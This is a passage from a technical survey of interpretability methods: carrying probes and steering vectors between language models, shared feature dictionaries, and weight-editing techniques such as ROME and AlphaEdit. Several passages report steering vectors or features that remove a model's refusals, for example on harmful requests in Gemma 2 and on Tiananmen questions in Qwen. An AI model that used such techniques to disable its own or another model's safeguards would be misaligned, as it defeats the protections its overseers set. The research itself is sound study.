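Each word that two models share provides a matching pair of vectors, so one can fit a map directly between the models. Murphy and Brostow fitted Procrustes maps (rotations) on 6,000 words for 56 pairs of language models from different families, then steered with 300 other words. They measured how well each carried vector reproduced the side effects of the target's own vector. For instance, steering towards "dog" should raise "puppy" more than an unrelated word. Across about 2,500 other words, the two vectors' side effects had an average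 rank correlation of 0.78 in the middle layers, compared with 0.85 for the best linear map, fitted by ridge regression. The paper's main result is the ratio of these correlations, by which a rotation recovers 92% of the steering of the best linear map.

That ratio is weak evidence of how well either map works. The table compares both maps with the target's own vector, including in models that process or generate images.

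| Target | Measure | Rotation | Best linear map | Target's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, middle layers | Correlation of side effects | 0.78 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, which answers questions about images | New object named | 87% | 84% | 99% |
| SDXL, which generates images | New object drawn | 55% | 66% | 89% |
| Image classifiers trained without text | Rise in the class score, nats | 3.10 | 3.68 | 13.5 |

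Murphy and Brostow subtracted the vector for "dog" from the vector for "elephant" in Llama 3.1 8B, a model trained only on text. They rotated the result and added it to Qwen3-VL's activations for a photo of a dog, and Qwen3-VL described an elephant. When they changed only one half of a composite photo in this way, Qwen3-VL reported the new object in that half alone in 92% of tests.

Both Qwen3-VL and SDXL learned from images paired with text, so the classifiers are a stricter test of whether language and vision models agree. On the classifiers, the rotation had 84% of the effect of the best linear map but only 23% of the effect of the classifier's own vector. About two-thirds of the rise also appeared in related classes, so the vector conveyed a general category more than a particular object. Vision models trained without labels or text showed no such agreement, even with a classifier added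 afterwards.

The vocabulary accounts for much of the result between language models. A linear map between the rows of the output matrices, with no Jacobian, gave a correlation of 0.68. Ordinary activations did slightly better than the Jacobian lens, with correlations of 0.81 for a rotation and 0.89 for a linear map. The lens is more useful for Qwen3-VL's image activations, which have no output matrix of their own.

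Murphy and Brostow explain that a rotation and an overall rescaling can map one set of vectors onto another exactly when all the dot products within one set are proportional to those within the other. Normalization fixes the angles within each model, but it doesn't make them the same across models. Murphy and Brostow conjecture that the Platonic Representation Hypothesis explains why the angles would match.

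### Facts in models of different languages

A map can also carry a whole activation instead of a single direction. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, tested this with small language models that had each learned only one language. They fitted rotations on about 4,000 sentences and their translations. When they rotated the activation of a held-out sentence into the other model's space, the closest activation there was that of the correct translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 81.4% for an affine map. The affine map had a much lower squared error, so squared error is not a reliable guide to which map will work better.

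Zhou and colleagues then gave the English model a prompt such as "The capital of France is" and saved its activations at the country's name. They rotated these and used them to replace the German model's activations for a different country. This raised the German model's probability for the English prompt's answer in 85% of cases. For French, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese models, the figure was at least 66%. Activations from the target model itself raised the probability of the right answer in 76–98% of cases, depending on the language, and random activations did so in about half. Without the rotation, the English activations did worse than random ones.

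A trial counts as a success if the answer's probability rises at all, even from 1% to 2%, although the paper describes this as flipping the prediction. Chance is 50%, so the model's own activations (98%) beat chance by 48 points, and the German result beats it by 35, or about 73% as much. For each language, Zhou and colleagues also chose to replace the layers that worked best in the same test, which probably makes the results somewhat too favourable.

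### From small models to large ones

Transfer should be easier between models in the same family, which share a tokenizer and much of their training data. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used the same two transfer rules as Sadeghi and Becker. They trained the forward and reverse maps together, with a penalty that encouraged each map to reverse the other.

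Averaged over eight datasets, a probe carried from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M was about as accurate as one trained on the larger model. Steering was less reliable. Chen and colleagues carried vectors that make a model answer in another language between Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For some languages, the carried vector worked about as well as the target model's own vector, and for others it hardly worked at all. It tended to work better for languages more common in the training data. Results were weaker for vectors that make a model follow formatting instructions.

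They also ran the first part of the 2B model, mapped its activations into the 9B model, and ran the rest of the 9B model on the result. The loss was 3.28 nats, compared with 2.52 for the 2B model alone and 2.36 for the 9B model alone. Mapping the activations to the 9B model and back raised the 2B model's loss only slightly, to 2.53. The forward map therefore kept the 2B model's information, but not in a form that the 9B model could fully use.

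Bello and colleagues had more success with the same pair of models. They computed a vector that stops Gemma 2 2B from refusing harmful requests and transferred it to the 9B version, where it worked about as well as a vector computed in the 9B model itself. They averaged only 15 responses at each steering strength, so the test could have missed a moderate difference.

The second test covered a range of multiple-choice tasks. On most of them, the 9B model's preferences under the carried vector correlated strongly with those under its own vector. This is weak evidence, because both sets of answers come from the same model on the same questions, and the correlation would be perfect even if neither vector did anything. The formula in the paper also adds the map's constant *b* to every carried steering vector. The constant should cancel, by the derivation above, and including it shifts every vector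 in the same direction, whatever the behaviour.

Bello and colleagues did not test other model families, and they note that a concurrent study found mixed or negative results for affine maps.

### Translation without paired texts

All these maps require matching inputs, such as the same texts or words, or a text and its translation. A researcher who can run both models can meet this requirement, but it is an obstacle for somebody who has only a database of stored vectors and does not know which model produced them.

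Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, developed a method for this case, vec2vec. It works on text embeddings, which are single vectors that represent whole texts, usually for search. From each of two embedding models, Jha and colleagues took a million embeddings of different texts. They trained a network to convert both kinds into a shared space and from there into either model's space. The training has four goals:

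- A second network should be unable to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones.
- An embedding that goes into the shared space and back should stay the same.
- So should one that goes to the other model's space and back.
- Dot products between texts should survive the translation.

The first goal alone is not enough, because a translator could put all texts about cooking where those about football belong and still produce a realistic collection. For one pair of models, removing either the goal for dot products or the goal for a round trip through the other model cut accuracy from 91% to zero.

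Jha and colleagues measured accuracy by translating an embedding and checking whether the closest of 8,192 real embeddings belonged to the same text. Accuracy among five text-embedding models was 82–100%. Three of the models started from the same pretrained network, BERT, and their embeddings matched almost perfectly without any translation, so pairs with different starting networks are a better test of translation. For those pairs, accuracy was also 82–100% on texts like the training data, but only 1–60% on medical records. Accuracy for translation to and from CLIP, which learned from both images and text, ranged from 0% to 72%. Training was unstable, and they kept the best of several runs.

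Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, replaced the networks with a single linear map. The method first groups each model's embeddings into 20 clusters and matches the clusters by how similar they are to one another. Suppose clusters 1, 2 and 3 in model A have these similarities, and so do clusters *a*, *b* and *c* in model B:

| Similarity | Pair in A | Pair in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 and 2 | *a* and *c* |
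| 0.3 | 1 and 3 | *b* and *c* |
| 0.1 | 2 and 3 | *a* and *b* |

Cluster 1 appears in the first two rows, as does *c*, so they match. Cluster 2 therefore matches *a*, and 3 matches *b*. With real data, the similarities agree only roughly, so an algorithm searches for the best overall matching, and Dar repeats the clustering and matching 30 times to reduce errors.

The matched clusters then serve as landmarks. Dar describes every text by its similarity to each landmark, pairs each embedding in A with the average of the 50 embeddings in B that have the most similar descriptions, and fits a Procrustes map to these approximate pairs. Dar then uses the map to find better pairs and refits it to them, repeating this for 50–100 rounds.

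On the same models, this method reached 96–100% accuracy, although one pair of models sometimes reached only about 90%. It took under ten minutes on a CPU, while vec2vec needs one to seven days on a GPU. It also needed far fewer texts than vec2vec, about 26,000 per model.

Translated vectors can score well on this test without closely matching the real ones. After Dar subtracted the average embedding, the cosine similarity between translated and real embeddings was 0.49–0.71. Unrelated vectors in a space with hundreds of dimensions usually have a similarity near zero, so 0.5 is enough to pick out the right text among thousands. But at 0.5, the translation captures only a quarter of the real embedding's squared length, and a probe that relies on the rest would fail.

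Neither study tests the hidden layers of language models, where the method faces extra difficulties. Developers train embedding models to give similar texts similar vectors, which makes clusters meaningful. Hidden activations, however, exist for every token and also reflect the token's position and the model's next prediction. The very large activations that Delisle and Tan studied could dominate the similarities unless removed first. Zhou and colleagues show that a rotation between hidden layers can work well, but they fitted it on translated sentences and did not try to find it without them. One could test the method there by fitting maps between the same two layers with and without paired texts, then comparing how well each map carries a set of probes.

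## Building one feature dictionary for several models

An SAE has tens of thousands of directions, and labelling them is expensive. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) needed about 500,000 queries to Claude for each experiment. If several models shared one dictionary, researchers could label it once and compare the models feature by feature. But a shared dictionary can hide differences between models if the training method rewards common features, and it can show false differences if the method is designed to look for differences.

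### Mapping a model into a labelled dictionary

Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Atlas-Alignment*, reuse an existing SAE with about 16,000 labelled features from one layer of Gemma 2 2B. They connect a new model in three steps:

1. Run 500,000 sentences through both models. For each sentence, record the highest value that every SAE feature reaches in Gemma and that every neuron reaches in one layer of the new model.
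2. Fit a Procrustes map between the two tables. This gives each neuron a row of numbers that describes it as a mixture of labelled features.
3. Choose one or more labels and compute the cosine similarity between that choice and each neuron's row.

Suppose the labels are "chess" and "dreams", and two neurons have the rows (0.4, 0.3) and (0, 0.5). The label "chess" is the vector (1, 0), and its cosine similarities with the two rows are 0.8 and 0. The first neuron is therefore the better match, and (0.8, 0) can serve as a steering vector for chess.

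Puri and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 and on versions of Qwen 2.5, Ministral and Llama 3.1 with up to 8 billion parameters. They carried over 100 random features and checked whether each still picked out the sentences that activate it in Gemma. The average AUC was 0.80–0.86, depending on the model and layer. On one Llama layer, using a tenth of the sentences lowered the AUC only from 0.86 to 0.84, so adding a model takes little data. Steering five Llama layers at once achieved 85% of the possible increase in texts about the chosen topic, compared with 2% for random directions.

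In another test, the map identified the right neuron out of 454 almost every time. This is weaker evidence for reusing labels than it seems, because the test didn't use the labels. Its queries came from Gemma's activations on sentences known to activate the neuron. Like any frozen dictionary, Gemma's SAE also can't reveal features that only the new model has.

### One pair of adapters per model

Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, first build a common space and then train a single SAE in it. Each model has two adapters, which are linear maps into and out of a space with 3,072 dimensions. All models share two small networks that process the vectors on the way in and out. Training encourages activations to be preserved when they are mapped into the common space and back, and to match the second model's activations when they are mapped from one model to another. It also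 places vectors for the same text closer together than vectors for different texts.

Kim and colleagues trained the space on the middle layers of Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Falcon3-3B, then trained an SAE in it with 32,768 features, of which 32 are active at a time. To test the method on a new model, they froze everything already trained and fitted only adapters for OLMo-2-7B, so that its vectors matched the average of the other four models' vectors. An adapter pair has 13–25 million parameters, and 10,000 text positions were enough to align OLMo well.

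Replacing a model's activations with the shared SAE's reconstruction raised the model's loss by 0.19–0.40 nats, compared with 0.06–0.13 for an SAE of the same size trained on that model alone. The increase was 2.3–5.7 times as large with the shared SAE. Kim and colleagues describe this as retaining 94–99% of the usefulness of the model's own SAE, but their baseline sets all activations to zero, which raises the loss by 4.5–8.7 nats. Any reasonable SAE would score well against that baseline. The adapters alone changed the loss by less than 0.05 nats, so most of the increase comes from the SAE.

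Kim and colleagues measured agreement with the Jaccard index, the number of features active in both models divided by the number active in either. On the same inputs, it averaged 0.59–0.61 for every pair of models, including pairs with OLMo. With 32 active features in each model, an index of 0.60 means that the two models share 24.

For each of 590 candidate features, Kim and colleagues also compared the inputs that activate it most in different models. The median Jaccard index was 0.569, and two equally long lists with this index share about 73% of their entries. About 295 features therefore have at least this much overlap, but the typical overlap in the dictionary is unclear because the paper doesn't explain how the candidates, only 1.8% of the dictionary, were chosen. The median would be a good estimate if they were a random sample, but if they were features that fire often or already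 seemed to agree, the other 32,178 could overlap much less. The paper's two examples, a feature for cardinal numbers (0.85) and one for nationalities (0.82), are from the top tenth of the candidates.

The average of 0.60 across inputs is inconclusive because it weights each feature by how often it fires, so a small number of frequent features could account for most of it.

All these results apply to models that passed a screening test. Kim and colleagues fitted a linear map between each of nine candidates and Llama, and rejected five, including Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B, because the map matched almost no texts correctly. This doesn't prove that those model families are incompatible with the others. For example, Sadeghi and Becker successfully used affine maps to transfer probes between Gemma 3 12B and two other models.

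### Separate encoders for one shared list

Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, do without the common space. Each model has its own encoder and decoder for a single list of 32,768 features, of which 128 are active at a time. If *a*ₘ is the list of feature strengths that model *m*'s encoder computes for a token, the method keeps the 128 features with the highest values in

Σₘ *a*ₘ / ‖*a*ₘ‖

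The division keeps a model with large activations from determining which features are active. Suppose only one feature can be active, and the strengths are (1, 0) in one model and (300, 400) in another. The plain sum is (301, 400), which selects the second feature. After the division, the sum is (1, 0) + (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, 0.8), which selects the first. When Ognev and colleagues left out the division, Gemma accounted for 93% of the total across four models.

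In half of the training steps, the feature strengths from one randomly chosen model determine which features are selected, so the dictionary also works when only one model is running. Each decoder is also trained to reconstruct its own model's activations from every other model's feature strengths.

Ognev and colleagues trained the dictionary on late layers of Qwen3-1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. When each model selected its own features, the dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for four separate SAEs and 57.4% for an ordinary crosscoder. Its reconstructions changed the models' predictions about 20% more than the separate SAEs' reconstructions did. On the same token, two models shared 78 of their 128 active features on average, and all four shared 59, where chance would give about three.

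Few labels were clear, but those that were carried over fairly well between models. Ognev and colleagues generated labels for 100 features and had each label rated for clarity in each model, on a scale from 0 to 1. Only 11% of the ratings reached 0.9, about the same as for separate SAEs (4–10%). Labels that reached 0.9 in at least one model averaged 0.85 across all four.

Twelve labelled features also served as steering vectors. At a moderate strength, they raised the share of texts about the labelled concept by 16–22 percentage points in every model, while random features changed it by at most 4 points. Features that detect particular words, such as the names of months, had no effect even at high strengths, so a shared label does not guarantee that a feature is useful for steering.

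Ognev and colleagues tested how well new models can be added to the dictionary. They left out each of the four models in turn, trained the dictionary on the other three, froze it, and fitted an encoder and decoder for the model they had left out. The added model's reconstruction explained 97–98% as much variance as that of an SAE trained on the model alone for equally long. For Gemma, a linear map in the style of Atlas-Alignment reached only 69%, although this test requires a second map back to Gemma's activations, which labelling and steering don't need.

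Adding a model took 45–49 minutes on one GPU. The new encoder and decoder have as many parameters as a separate SAE, so the method saves labelling work rather than training.

### Slots reserved for one model

Jiralerspong and Bricken designed their crosscoder to find differences. They compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a version of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned by DeepSeek. Of the 131,072 features in each dictionary, they reserved 5% for each model and left 90% for both. The reconstructions are

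*â*_A = *D*_A *f*_A + *S*_A *f*_S

*â*_B = *D*_B *f*_B + *S*_B *f*_S

where *f*_A and *f*_B are the strengths of the reserved features, *f*_S contains the strengths of the shared ones, and the matrices hold the features' directions. A feature reserved for A has no direction in B, so B's reconstruction error never affects its direction. An ordinary crosscoder, by contrast, favours shared features.

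The drawback is that researchers fix the number of reserved features before training. If A has only 2,000 features that B lacks, training can use the other 4,554 slots for anything that reduces A's error, including features that B also has.

A toy model with known answers shows both effects. It has 2,048 concepts, of which 51 exist only in A and 51 only in B. The directions in B are a random affine transformation of those in A. A crosscoder with reserved slots recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder, especially when the dictionary was smaller than the number of concepts. It usually also produced more false positives. Some of these were shared concepts in reserved slots, and others matched no concept.

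On Llama and Qwen, both kinds of crosscoder explained 81.7% of the variance. Jiralerspong and Bricken did not compare them with SAEs trained on a single model. The overlap of active features isn't informative either, because both models use the same list of strengths for the shared features. Each dictionary covers only two models, so adding a third requires a new dictionary. Collecting the activations takes about 24 hours on three H100 GPUs, and training takes another 24 hours on one.

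Jiralerspong and Bricken tested whether a feature was exclusive to one of two real models by mapping its direction into the other model with a separately fitted affine map, then steering both models. Claude rated how similar the effects were, giving the highest exclusivity score, 5, to features whose effects were completely different. Features from reserved slots received this score more often than the most one-sided features of an ordinary crosscoder did.

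However, a bad map can also produce a high score. One feature that scored 5 makes Llama write about floating islands. Steering Qwen with the carried direction produced repetitive sentences about "the user", which is weak evidence that Qwen has no representation of floating islands. Like Bello and colleagues' formula, the formula for carrying directions also wrongly includes the map's constant, which may make features look more exclusive than they are.

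The most convincing examples have large, specific effects on behaviour. In Qwen, strengthening one feature produced propaganda for the Chinese Communist Party, and weakening it led the model to answer questions about Tiananmen Square that it normally refuses. In Llama, another feature produced claims of American superiority. Tested on 30 prompts each, both features strongly affected their own model and had almost no effect on the other. A feature in GPT-OSS-20B controls refusals on copyright grounds. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Weakening it stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly made up the text it was supposed to reproduce.

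Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that most features in the reserved slots do not reflect meaningful differences in behaviour. They also count a feature as exclusive if its direction has no linear counterpart in the other model, even though that model may still represent the concept. They trained the dictionary five times with different seeds or numbers of reserved slots, and found the Communist Party feature every time and the American feature four times. Narrower features, such as one for Taiwan's status, appeared in only two or three runs.

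### What share of features is common

The answer varies widely with the method and the measure:

| Dictionary | Measure | Share that looks common |
|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | Features whose strengths correlate above 0.5 between models | 35% |
| SharedSAE | The same | 86% |
| SharedSAE | Features active on at least 0.1% of tokens in all four models, out of the whole dictionary | 33% |
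| SharedSAE | The same, out of features that reach 0.1% in at least one model | 79% |
| SAE in the adapters' common space | Active features that two models share on the same input | 75% |
| Crosscoder with reserved slots | Features available to both models | 90%, set in advance |

The first two rows cover the same four models, so the difference comes from the method. Separate SAEs understate what the models have in common, because SAEs differ even when trained on the same model. Ognev and colleagues trained two SAEs on one model with different seeds, and the median correlation between best-matching features was only 0.77, compared with 0.43 across models.

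SharedSAE, on the other hand, may overstate how much the models have in common. Every feature has a direction of length 1 in every model, so it can't be absent from any of them. Suppose a concept exists only in Qwen and has a strength of 2. When training reconstructs Llama's activation from Qwen's strengths, the concept adds a vector of length 2 that doesn't belong there, so training discourages such features. Ognev and colleagues also planted 512 known concepts in synthetic models and found that sharing a dictionary did not reduce the number recovered. This is reassuring about concepts the models share, but it does not show that a concept found in only one model would be recovered.

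The amount of text tested also affects how many features seem specific to one model. On 20,000 tokens, 1,397 SharedSAE features did, but only 305 of them still did on 100,000 tokens. Ognev and colleagues then examined the 66 model-specific features whose strengths correlated least across models, and found that only 24, or 0.07% of the dictionary, clearly responded in one model alone. This figure does not estimate how much the models differ, because the check left out the 59% of features that were active on fewer than 0.1% of tokens in every model and could not detect concepts that the dictionary had failed to learn.

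When a feature seems exclusive to model A, a researcher can train a probe on B's activations to predict when the feature fires in A. If the probe succeeds on new texts, B has the information, even if the dictionary or the map missed it. To look for differences that a shared dictionary has hidden, the researcher can train a small SAE on the part of each model's activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

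## Writing a new fact into the weights

Knowledge editing changes a model's weights, unlike probes, maps and shared dictionaries. For instance, an edit can make a model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" instead of "Paris". The main methods calculate the weight change with a formula instead of training the model on examples. The change gives a layer a new output for one subject and alters its other outputs as little as possible.

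These methods treat an MLP layer as a memory, but they define keys and values for the whole layer rather than for each neuron. The key *k* is the vector of all the neurons' strengths at one token. The value is *Wk*, where *W* is the layer's second matrix, which an edit changes.

### Choosing the fact and the layer

An edit request consists of a subject, a relation and a new object, such as "Pierre Curie", "area of work" and "medicine" (he was a physicist). It covers only one direction, so "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits.

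Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), the method on which most later ones build. They chose the layer by causal tracing, which runs the same prompt three times:

1. Run the prompt normally and save all the activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the subject's embeddings, so that the model usually loses the answer.
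3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one saved activation at one layer and token. The rise in the correct answer's probability measures how much that activation matters.

In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring the activation at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6. For these two figures, Meng and colleagues restored ten neighbouring layers at a time, because restoring a single layer's MLP output had almost no effect. The tracing therefore identifies a region of the model more than a single layer.

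### Finding the key and the value

To compute the key, ROME runs the model on texts that end with the subject's name and records how strongly the neurons activate at the name's last token. Since the preceding words affect the key, ROME puts each of 50 random snippets of 2–10 tokens in front of the name and averages the results.

The value *v* must make the model give the new answer. ROME finds it by gradient descent on the layer's output at the subject's last token, with all the weights fixed. The search maximizes the probability of "medicine" after "Pierre Curie's area of work is". It also penalizes changes in the model's predictions after "Pierre Curie is a", so that the model still treats him as the same kind of thing. The search is short. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) uses at most 25 steps per fact for MEMIT, a successor to ROME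 that finds its targets in a similar way.

### Solving for the weight change

The new matrix *W* + Δ*W* must turn *k* into *v*, so Δ*W k* must equal the residual *r* = *v* − *Wk*. Many matrices satisfy this condition. ROME picks the one that least disturbs a large sample of other keys *k*₁, *k*₂ and so on, which it collects from Wikipedia text. The output for key *k*ᵢ changes by Δ*W k*ᵢ, so the quantity to minimize is

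Σᵢ ‖Δ*W k*ᵢ‖² = trace(Δ*W C* Δ*W*ᵀ), where *C* = Σᵢ *k*ᵢ*k*ᵢᵀ

The matrix *C* summarizes everything the calculation needs to know about the preserved keys. To minimize the sum under the condition Δ*W k* = *r*, introduce a vector Λ of Lagrange multipliers, one for each output coordinate. Setting the derivative to zero gives

Δ*W C* = Λ*k*ᵀ, so Δ*W* = Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ

Inserting this into the condition gives Λ(*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*) = *r*. The update is therefore

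Δ*W* = (*v* − *Wk*)(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*)

Multiplying *C* by a constant doesn't change the result, so an average over a sample of keys works as well as the sum.

For example, let *W* be the identity matrix, *k* = (1, 1) and *v* = (0, 2). The layer currently returns (1, 1) for this key, so the residual is (−1, 1). Suppose the preserved keys are four copies of a common key (1, 0) and one copy of a rare key (0, 1), so *C* = diag(4, 1). Then *C*⁻¹*k* = (0.25, 1) and *k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k* = 1.25, and dividing the first by the second gives (0.2, 0.8). The table compares the resulting update with the update when *C* is the identity, which treats the two keys as equally common.

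| *C* | Δ*W* | Common key's output moves by | Rare key's output moves by | Total squared change over the five keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| diag(4, 1) | [[−0.2, −0.8], [0.2, 0.8]] | 0.28 | 1.13 | 1.6 |
| Identity | [[−0.5, −0.5], [0.5, 0.5]] | 0.71 | 0.71 | 2.5 |

Both updates turn (1, 1) into (0, 2) exactly. The first has a smaller total because it moves most of the disturbance to the rare key. ROME therefore protects frequent subjects by disturbing rare ones more, and it doesn't protect keys unlike anything in the sample.

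It is worth checking the denominator *k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k* before applying an edit, because a value far below normal makes the update enormous. The known trigger is a single-token subject at the start of the prompt. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) reproduced this failure in GPT-2 XL with an edit that moves China to Antarctica. The update was about a thousand times its usual size, and the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose 50-fold. A corrected version of ROME avoids this failure.

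### Efficacy, generalization and specificity

Researchers judge an edit by three standard measures:

- **Efficacy** is the share of edits for which the model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit, such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is".
- **Generalization** is the share of paraphrases that get the new answer, such as "Pierre Curie's expertise is in the field of".
- **Specificity** is the share of unrelated prompts whose answers stay the same, such as "Robert Millikan's area of work is".

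In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) call the first "reliability" and the third "locality".

The two usual benchmarks apply these definitions differently. CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built for ROME, contains 21,919 false statements to write into a model. An edit counts as effective if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, even if some third answer is more probable than both. For specificity, CounterFact uses similar subjects for which the old answer is true and checks that the old answer is still more probable than the new one. zsRE consists of questions with real answers, and an edit counts as effective only if the correct answer is the model's top prediction. Its specificity score is the model's accuracy on a random unrelated question. That score is often below 30% before any editing, so only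 the change after editing is informative. Both benchmarks mostly miss an edit's effects on facts that follow from the edited one.

The measures have to be read together. On CounterFact, ordinary fine-tuning of the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on one fact at a time reached 100% efficacy and 96.6% generalization, but only 10.3% specificity, because the model gave the new answer for similar subjects too. ROME scored 99.9%, 99.1% and 78.9% on the same measures, compared with 83.0% specificity for the unedited model. In the Curie example, GPT-2 XL already gave astronomy as its answer for Millikan, which was wrong. ROME left that answer unchanged, while two other methods made the model call him a medical scientist.

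### Editing thousands of facts at once

ROME protects the keys in its sample but not the facts it has already edited. In the example above, a second edit for the key (0, 1) would also shift the output for (1, 1) by the second edit's entire residual, undoing the first edit.

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, solve for all the edits together. Their method, MEMIT, puts the keys of the new facts in the columns of a matrix *K*₁ and the residuals in the columns of *R*. It then minimizes

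‖Δ*W K*₁ − *R*‖² + trace(Δ*W C*₀ Δ*W*ᵀ)

The first term is the error on the new facts and the second is the disturbance to old keys. The solution is

Δ*W* = *R K*₁ᵀ(*C*₀ + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Unlike ROME, MEMIT doesn't force the layer to return the new values exactly. With *C*₀ = diag(4, 1), the single edit from the example moves the output only 56% of the way, from (1, 1) to (0.44, 1.56), but the outputs for the common and rare keys move by only 0.16 and 0.63. The scale of *C*₀ now matters because it sets the balance between old and new facts. With a *C*₀ ten times smaller, the edit would go 93% of the way. Meng and colleagues set *C*₀ to the average of *kk*ᵀ over a sample of keys, multiplied by a factor of typically 15,000.

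MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). It first finds the activation that the residual stream should have after layer 8 at the subject's last token. The edit to layer 3 then closes a sixth of the gap between the current activation and this target, the edit to layer 4 closes a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 closes the rest. Each layer would contribute a sixth of the total change if every layer reached its target. MEMIT recomputes the activations after editing each layer because a change in one layer alters the keys in the next.

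Writing 10,000 facts into GPT-J took 7.4 hours because the code searched for the target activations one at a time. GPT-J fit on one GPU with 48 GB of memory, but the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX needed two GPUs.

### Using only directions that preserved keys leave free

In both methods, the new facts compete with the old ones for the same weights. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to avoid the competition by confining the update to directions that the preserved keys do not use. They collect keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix *K*₀ and compute the eigenvectors of *K*₀*K*₀ᵀ. An eigenvector with an eigenvalue of zero is at right angles to every preserved key. If *P* is the projection onto these eigenvectors, then *P K*₀ = 0, and an update of the form Δ*P* leaves every preserved output unchanged:

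(*W* + Δ*P*)*K*₀ = *W K*₀

AlphaEdit then chooses Δ to minimize

‖(*W* + Δ*P*)*K*₁ − *V*₁‖² + ‖Δ*P*‖² + ‖Δ*P K*ₚ‖²

where *V*₁ holds the new values and *K*ₚ the keys of earlier edits. The second term keeps the update small and the third protects earlier edits. With *R* = *V*₁ − *W K*₁, the solution is

Δ*P* = *R K*₁ᵀ*P*(*K*ₚ*K*ₚᵀ*P* + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ*P* + *I*)⁻¹

The two-dimensional example has no free direction, because the preserved keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) span the whole space, so *P* is zero and AlphaEdit can't make the edit. Adding a third dimension, in which both preserved keys are zero, creates a free direction. If the new fact's key is (1, 1, 0.5), the projection keeps only (0, 0, 0.5). Without the penalty on size, an update that sends (0, 0, 1) to 2*r* gives the new fact exactly the right output and leaves the outputs for the two preserved keys unchanged. But it also changes the output for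 any other key with a nonzero third coordinate. The output for (0, 0, 1) changes by 2.83, far more than for any key in the ROME example. With the penalty, the edit would move the new fact's output only a fifth of the way to its target, because so little of its key lies in the free direction.

In real models, hardly any eigenvalues are exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues treat those below 0.01 as zero. The protection is therefore approximate, and it covers only the sampled keys. The table shows results on CounterFact, in percent.

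| Model | Method | Edits | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6B | None | 0 | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| GPT-J, 6B | ROME | 10,000, one by one | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| GPT-J, 6B | MEMIT | 10,000 at once | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| GPT-NeoX, 20B | MEMIT | 10,000 at once | 97.2 | 82.2 | 70.8 |
| GPT-J, 6B | MEMIT | 2,000 in batches of 100 | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| GPT-J, 6B | AlphaEdit | 2,000 in batches of 100 | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 |
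| Llama 3, 8B | None | 0 | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| Llama 3, 8B | MEMIT | 2,000 in batches of 100 | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3, 8B | AlphaEdit | 2,000 in batches of 100 | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

ROME had three scores near 50% after 10,000 edits, which is what a model would get by choosing between the old and new answers at random. MEMIT had lower specificity after 2,000 edits in 20 batches than after 10,000 at once, so successive batches also seem to damage a model more than one large batch.

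AlphaEdit does best in both models, but it still lowers Llama's specificity by about 22 points. The specificity prompts don't mention the edited subjects, so the model's answers can change only if the update also acts on the keys of other words. Some of those keys must have components in the directions that AlphaEdit treats as free.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same scores as the original paper on its three models, but the edited models generated incoherent text. They could not determine whether the editing or the published code caused this. AlphaEdit also worked well on Qwen2.5-3B, with 99.8% efficacy and 80.0% specificity, but reached only 45.3% efficacy on Gemma 2 2B. Gemma 2 normalizes each MLP layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, which may rescale the edit. AlphaEdit failed on Phi-3 too, but that result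 is weak evidence about the method. The unedited model already assigned about equal probability to "Paris" and "Berlin" where "Paris" was correct, so something was probably wrong before the editing began.

Fang and colleagues tested up to 3,000 edits, and Suresh and Hariharan found severe damage at 5,000. Anyone who only needs up-to-date answers from a system can instead store the new facts as text and add the relevant ones to the prompt. Ren and colleagues found that this beat every weight-editing method they tested.

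### Does locating a fact help to edit it?

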